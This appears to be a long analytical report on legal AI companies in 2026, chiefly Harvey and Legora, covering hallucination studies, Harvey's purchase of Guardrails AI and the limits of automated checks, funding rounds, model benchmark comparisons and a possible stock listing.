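Varun Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Their 2025 article in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* found that the tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes. All of the tools searched for real legal sources before answering, so access to the right documents wasn't enough to prevent errors. The tools have changed since then, and the test didn't include Harvey, though Harvey now relies on LexisNexis for case law.

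A newer result does include Harvey, but it comes from an anonymous forum post. *Found a benchmark report on GPT sol, Harvey and Lucio AI* relays scores from a Singapore test of legal AI. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 39.2%, while the legal product Lucio scored 27.5% and Harvey scored 7.8%.

This would be embarrassing for Harvey if it held up, since customers pay it for something better than a general model. But the post doesn't describe the questions, the grading or which version of Harvey was tested. If the questions were about Singapore case law, a product without access to the right database would do badly however reliable its agents were. The post is too little evidence for a firm to choose its software on, but a firm could reasonably ask Harvey about the result.

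LAB doesn't fill the gap, because its outside rankings cover models, not the products lawyers buy. Harvey could settle much of this by letting an outside evaluator test its full product with and without the guards. The comparison would also show what buying Guardrails AI had added.

### What the checks can't catch

Fake cases are becoming a smaller part of the problem. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, observed in February 2026 that the errors are now often false quotations or misstatements of the law. These are harder to detect because the case itself exists.

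Hicks explains the main types of error for Free Law Project, a non-profit that runs the free legal database CourtListener. The project's lookup tool compares citations with more than 18 million in the database, so it can identify a case that doesn't exist, but it can't check whether a real case supports the argument. A lawyer needs a citator, which tracks how courts have treated earlier decisions, to find out whether a later court has overturned the case.

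| Mistake | An automatic check | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| An invented case | Look the citation up in a database | Little, if the database is complete |
| An invented quotation | Search the decision for the quoted words | A real quotation taken out of context |
| A real case that doesn't support the point | Have a model compare the claim with the decision | A subtle misreading |
| An overturned case | Look it up in a citator | A case that is still valid but has lost much of its force |
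| Personal data in the output | Search for names, addresses and numbers | A client's secret that contains none of these |
| A missing issue | Compare the memo with a list of required points | Anything that isn't on the list |
| A bad concession | None that is reliable | Most of them |

A validator can't catch every leak from the wording alone. It can recognise an email address, but the highest price a client is willing to pay looks like any other number. It is safer to keep the agent from opening the wrong file, which is the purpose of the ethical walls that Harvey copies from Intapp. *Harvey Inks Deal To Integrate Privilege Protection Into AI* (Millis, 2026) reported that the two companies had agreed in February 2026 to build Intapp's privilege protection into Harvey's software.

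Missing issues are the more serious weakness. For Crestview, a firm could require the memo to discuss each of the eight material contracts, and software could easily enforce that. The check would catch a memo that skipped the licence, but not one that discussed it at length without mentioning that the licence would stop being exclusive.

The firm could add questions about exclusivity, consent, termination and payments. The list would start to look like a LAB rubric, and it would catch a lot, since many problems recur from one deal to the next. But the most important clause in a real deal may be an unusual one that nobody thought to put on the list.

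Judgment is even harder to reduce to rules. Hicks cites research by Harvey on briefs written by AI, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to concede, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. They also relied on decisions that courts had set aside, which a citator would catch. Unnecessary concessions are harder to catch, because good lawyers sometimes concede a weak point to keep the judge's trust on a stronger one. Hicks concludes that only a lawyer who knows the client and the case can tell whether a concession is a mistake or good tactics.

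Guards would still save that lawyer from looking up every citation, leaving more time for the argument. But a busy partner might read a memo less carefully because it has passed a dozen automatic checks and looks finished. Firms would have to tell their lawyers exactly what the software had checked, so that the lawyers knew what they still had to do themselves.

### Harvey's other purchases and the open-source project

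Guardrails AI was the fourth company that Harvey bought in 2026.

| Company | When | What it made | What Harvey wanted it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexus | January | AI software for product demonstrations | Faster work on products for in-house teams |
| Lume | March | Software that moves data between systems | Connecting Harvey to customers' systems |
| Benchmark | July | Software that helps asset managers use past knowledge in new deals | Its team joined product and engineering |
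| Guardrails AI | September | Checks and simulations for AI agents | More reliable agents |

At least some of these were small. Lume had five employees and had raised $4.2 million a few months earlier, according to Legal IT Insider's *Harvey acquires data integration startup Lume* (2026). Harvey's chief technology officer, Siva Gurumurthy, called the purchase the company's second acquisition of the year "focused on talent". Benchmark's product was for investors rather than lawyers. Latham & Watkins (2026), which advised on that deal too, described the product as a way for investors to capture what their firm already knows. Harvey already had asset managers among its customers, so it had potential buyers for the product.

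Talent must also have been a large part of what Harvey wanted from Guardrails AI, because the framework was free. Harvey could have used it without buying the company, and Legora or any law firm that builds its own agents can use it too. But the free code doesn't give them the team's experience of writing these checks and finding out where they fail. Harvey also took over Snowglobe, which isn't part of the free framework.

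Harvey didn't say what would happen to the open-source project. Its licence lets people keep using and changing the versions they already have despite the sale, but somebody still has to fix bugs and adapt the framework to new models. Harvey said the Guardrails team would start immediately on Harvey's applied AI work, which may leave little time for maintenance.

Guardrails Hub is at greater risk than the rest of the project because developers install its ready-made validators through an online service that someone has to maintain. Volunteers could copy the framework and continue it under another name, but they would also need to replace that service. Harvey also didn't say whether it would keep selling Snowglobe to companies outside the legal profession.

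## October to December 2026: a rival's $550 million round and talk of a stock listing

On 21 October 2026, six weeks after Harvey announced its round, the Swedish company Legora announced that it had also raised $550 million, at a valuation of $8.8 billion. Atreides Management, an American investment firm, led the round. Stanciuc (2026), in *Swedish legal AI firm Legora raises $550M led by Atreides*, reports that Legora's ARR had passed $200 million.

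Dotson's *Legal AI startup Legora raises $550M at $8.8B* (2026) gives the $8.8 billion as a post-money valuation, so investors bought 6.25% of the company (0.55 / 8.8). The valuation was 57% higher than in April, but lower than the $10 billion or more that Legora was reportedly seeking in August. Investors may have bargained the price down, or the August figure may have been Legora's target rather than an actual offer.

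Baron Capital, Capital Group, Fidelity, Glade Brook and JP Morgan joined the round as new investors. Baron, Capital Group and Fidelity mostly manage funds that hold listed shares, and firms like these often buy into private companies they expect to list. JP Morgan's growth equity arm had invested in Harvey in July but wasn't among the investors Harvey named in September. A different part of the bank may have bought the Legora shares, so the purchase doesn't necessarily mean JP Morgan changed its mind about Harvey.

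Dotson puts Legora's total funding at $866 million, but that figure must be incomplete. Legora raised $600 million in the spring, according to Tech.eu's *Legora extends Series D to $600M with backing from Atlassian and NVentures* (2026), so with the $550 million October round, it raised $1.15 billion in 2026 alone. If Dotson's figure excludes the October round, the total is about $1.4 billion, not far below Harvey's $1.7 billion.

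### The two companies side by side

| | Harvey | Legora |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the round | 9 September | 21 October |
| Post-money valuation | $15.5 billion | $8.8 billion |
| ARR | Over $400 million | Over $200 million |
| Revenue multiple | At most 39 | At most 44 |
| Customers | Nearly 2,500 or over 3,000 | Over 2,400 |
| Lawyers using the software | Over 200,000 | Over 140,000 |
| ARR per customer | About $133,000 to $160,000 | About $83,000 |
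| ARR per lawyer | About $2,000 | About $1,400 |
| In-house teams | 42% of revenue | Over 40% of new customers, third quarter |
| Largest American law firms | 80% of the Am Law 100 | Over half of the Am Law 50 |
| Employees | About 960 (June) | Over 1,000 |

The valuations are the easiest figures to compare because both include the new money and the rounds were only six weeks apart. The multiples are less certain because each company said only that its ARR had passed a round number. If Legora's ARR was $227 million rather than $200 million, the two multiples would be equal.

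Comparing the companies at similar sizes is more useful. In March, when Harvey's ARR was between $200 million and $250 million, investors valued it at $11 billion. When Legora reached a similar size in October, they valued it a fifth lower. Investors may have thought the second-largest company in the market was worth less, or they may have become more cautious after March, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released their bigger legal products.

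Legora is growing faster than Harvey in percentage terms, but Harvey's lead in ARR widened from about $150 million in the spring to about $200 million in the autumn. Legora doubled its ARR in less than six months, a growth rate of more than 12% a month, compared with about 10% for Harvey. At those rates Legora would need almost three years to overtake Harvey, and neither company can grow that fast for so long.

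The ARR figures may also measure slightly different things. Legora's chief executive, Junestrand (2026), says in *We just raised another $550 million* that the company was among the first in legal AI to charge by consumption, so a customer's bill depends on how much work the software does. These bills have no fixed yearly value, so the company has to estimate one, perhaps from a recent month. If several customers were closing large deals that month, ARR would be higher than the year's actual revenue.

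Legora's customer count has grown faster than its revenue. Tech.eu's *Legaltech Legora raises $550M Series D at $5.55B valuation* (2026) reported more than 800 customers in March. ARR was about $100 million soon afterwards, or roughly $125,000 per customer, and by October that average had fallen by about a third. Junestrand says Legora doesn't cut prices to win a deal, so the new customers are probably smaller. In-house legal teams made up over 40% of the customers Legora added in the third quarter, though they were a small part of its customer base a year earlier. That figure isn't comparable with Harvey's 42%, which is a share of revenue and covers both new and existing customers.

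If Harvey sells to 80 of the Am Law 100, at least six of the top 50 firms must be paying for both Harvey and Legora. At most 20 of the 100 firms aren't Harvey customers, so at least 30 of the top 50 are. Legora has at least 26 of the top 50, which brings the combined total to at least 56. A firm that already has both products can drop one at its next renewal without much disruption, which gives it a strong position in price negotiations.

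Legora's costs may be high for its size. If its average employee costs more than $200,000 a year in pay, benefits and office space, its staff alone cost more than its ARR. Stockholm salaries are lower than San Francisco's, but Legora has 18 offices, seven of them in North America, and the United States is its largest market by revenue. It is also hiring in the Asia-Pacific region. *Legora raises USD $550 million at USD $8.8 billion* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that it has more than 60 people in Sydney and plans to have over 100 across the region by the end of the year.

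### Legora's choice not to train a legal model

Harvey is spending part of its new money on training models. Junestrand says Legora decided in 2023 not to train a general legal model, partly because it couldn't afford to and partly because fine-tuning didn't seem to work at its scale. Legora sends each task to whichever model does it best, and trains models only for narrow jobs that the leading ones don't do well enough. Junestrand compares this to building boats rather than houses, because better models lift everything Legora has built.

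Harvey's abandoned case law model is good evidence for this view. Junestrand also argues that training a new generation of model costs billions, but the computing for Tenet probably cost a few million dollars at most. Harvey still relies on outside models for customers' everyday work, and its three specialised models do the kind of narrow job that Legora also trains models to do. The two companies' strategies are more alike than they sound, at least until Harvey builds the new generalist models it has promised.

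They differ more on price. Legora's consumption pricing passes some of the cost of heavy use to the customer, whereas a company charging a fixed price per user has to absorb it. Consumption pricing also makes the bill harder to predict, which a legal department with a fixed budget may not like.

Both companies also sell help from their staff along with the software. Legora employs more than 150 legal engineers, former lawyers who work inside customers' teams. They also help win new customers, which can be expensive. Junestrand describes one who flew from New York to Stockholm and spent a week and a half with the engineers there, building a feature that a large American firm needed before it would switch.

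### Newer models against Tenet

Junestrand's argument depends on general models continuing to improve at legal work. Only some have improved a great deal since Harvey presented Tenet in August. These are Vals AI's November results for several models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot, along with Tenet's August result on an earlier version of the test.

| Model | All-pass rate | Cost per task | Cost per completed task |
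|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | $7.33 | $45 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.9% | $4.14 | $32 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 11.7% | $9.00 | $77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.4% | $17.71 | $170 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.2% | $21.81 | $238 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.1% | $25.46 | $360 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | $19.37 | $387 |
| Tenet (August, earlier version) | 19.7% | $5.92 | $30 |

OpenAI made the largest gain. Its all-pass rate rose by 9.2 points between GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, slightly more than the 8.9 points Harvey reported from training Tenet. The gain also came with a much lower cost per task. Artificial Analysis found a similar improvement, from 8.6% to 15.0%, using its own harness and judges, so the gain probably isn't specific to one test.

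Moonshot's newer model, K3.1 Pro, did no better than K3, the model Harvey used. K3.1 Pro completed about 14 of the 120 tasks and K3 about 15, a difference well within chance, but K3.1 Pro used more than four times as many tokens. This suggests Harvey would gain little by training a new adapter for K3.1 Pro, though a model's score before training doesn't show how much training will improve it.

Oddly, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored lower than the company's Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, though by only five or six tasks. Artificial Analysis, which also penalises hallucinations, gave Fable 5.2 a score of 7.2% at a cost of nearly $40 per task. A firm that chose a model by general reputation could pay a lot for poor results on this kind of work.

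Seven models outside the table beat Tenet's August score, led by Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but none in the table did. Kimi K3 appears on both versions of the test, so it can be used to estimate roughly where Tenet would rank now. Tenet would come sixth, with about 21.8%, if it kept its full lead of 8.9 points over K3, and eighth if it only repeated its old score. So it would probably still be a good model for legal work in November, but no longer one of the best two.

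Even that estimate depends on which K3 score is the right baseline. K3 scored 14.9% in Mercor's late-August *Harvey LAB* ranking, second to Claude Opus 5 at 17.8%. Against that score, Tenet's gain would be 4.8 points instead of 8.9. Artificial Analysis had earlier given K3 26.7%. Because K3's score varies this much between setups, Harvey would need to enter Tenet in one of the outside rankings to show how it compares with newer models.

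### OpenAI's legal product

OpenAI released Astra for Law on 17 September. *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* (Riley, 2026) describes it as GPT-6 Astra with instructions for legal analysis and a search index of American case law, statutes, regulations and court rules, rather than a new model. The index covers more than 230 million web addresses, and its case law comes from CourtListener, a free database.

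OpenAI tested Astra for Law on 200 research questions from a private Vals AI set. The tool answered 54% correctly, compared with 38.7% for the same model with ordinary web search, a gap too large to be luck. OpenAI chose the test, and a lawyer still couldn't rely on a tool that gets almost half the answers wrong. But because the underlying model was the same, the gain must have come from the index and the instructions. In 2024, Harvey and OpenAI had trained a custom model on case law to do this job.

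For now, only selected firms can use Astra for Law, in ChatGPT and Codex. Software companies will later be able to build it into their own products, and OpenAI named Harvey and Legora as customers for that version. That version could make Harvey less dependent on LexisNexis for American case law but more dependent on OpenAI, and it wouldn't give Harvey an advantage over Legora.

OpenAI is also copying the personal help that Harvey and Legora offer. Its engineers have worked inside law firms to build tools for them. At Sullivan & Cromwell, the firm that apologised in April for invented citations, they built a tool that compares a new agreement with the firm's negotiating playbooks and earlier deals, then suggests changes. At Ropes & Gray, they worked on due diligence. Astra for Law launched with 26 plugins from other companies, including connections to iManage and Clio, and OpenAI made ChatGPT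 for Word generally available the same day.

### Harvey's work with Latham & Watkins

Harvey said in August that it wanted to bring Tenet's research into its product with new generalist models, and to extend LAB to more countries and kinds of work. It's unclear whether customers can use Tenet yet, or what the Guardrails AI team has built since it joined.

On 27 October, Lewallen (2026) reported in *Latham teams up with Harvey to develop AI fund formation tools* that the law firm Latham & Watkins was working with Harvey's engineers on software for setting up investment funds. Rene Mendoza, Latham's chief information officer, described it as a separate product within Harvey that combines agents, project management, document analysis and process automation. Harvey could later sell it to other firms.

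The work suits agents fairly well. Lawyers setting up a fund draft a main agreement, then negotiate side letters with individual investors who want special terms. Some investors have a right to any better terms that others receive, so someone has to track every promise across possibly hundreds of letters. Harvey already sells to asset managers, so it might eventually sell the product to the funds as well as to their lawyers.

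Latham is a Harvey customer, is helping to build a Harvey product, and represented the company in the September round and in two of its acquisitions. It is also advising OpenAI on how Astra for Law should handle ethical walls and clients' instructions. Large law firms often buy from their clients and work for competing companies, so none of this is improper in itself. But Latham's use of Harvey's software is weaker evidence of its quality than use by a firm that earns no fees from Harvey.

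### What a stock listing would reveal

Harvey has also talked to Latham about selling shares to the public. Lewallen (2026) reported on 6 November, in *Harvey held preliminary meetings with Latham advisors over potential listing*, that the talks were at an early stage and Harvey had no imminent plans to list. Business Insider had reported the talks first. Legora has said it wants to go public too, when the time is right.

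A listing would let employees and early investors sell their shares easily, and it would show whether a much larger group of buyers agreed with the $15.5 billion valuation. Preferred shares normally turn into ordinary ones when a company lists, so the September investors would lose their right to be paid back first.

Harvey has a reason to wait before listing. If public investors paid, say, 20 times ARR, Harvey would need $775 million of ARR to be worth $15.5 billion. At 10% growth a month, it would reach that about seven months after September. If it listed sooner, its shares could sell for less than investors paid in the last private round.

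As an American company, Harvey would most likely list in the United States, where it would have to publish a document describing its business, risks and finances, with at least two years of audited accounts. That document would contain many of the details missing from its announcements, though not all.

| What outsiders don't know | Would an American listing reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Revenue booked over the past year, and losses | Yes, in the audited accounts |
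| What Harvey pays for models | Partly, because the accounts show the total cost of serving customers but may not separate out models |
| The renewal rate | Probably, since subscription companies usually publish one |
| The terms of the investors' shares | Yes |
| The price of Guardrails AI | Only if it was large enough to matter to shareholders |
| Contracts with model suppliers | Yes, if the business depends heavily on them, though Harvey could black out sensitive terms |
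| How accurate its agents and guardrails are | No |

Investors would probably be most interested in the cost of serving customers. It would show whether Harvey keeps 75% of its revenue, like an ordinary software company, or pays much of it to its model suppliers. ARR, by contrast, isn't audited, and Harvey could keep defining it in its own way.

The document would also have to disclose any substantial stake in Harvey that its lawyers hold. Law firms sometimes take shares in young companies they advise, and if Latham had done so, it would be Harvey's investor as well as its customer and adviser.

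Harvey would not have to make any of these disclosures soon, even if it decides to list. American rules let a company submit a draft filing to the regulator privately first, so the public might see the accounts only a few weeks before trading begins.
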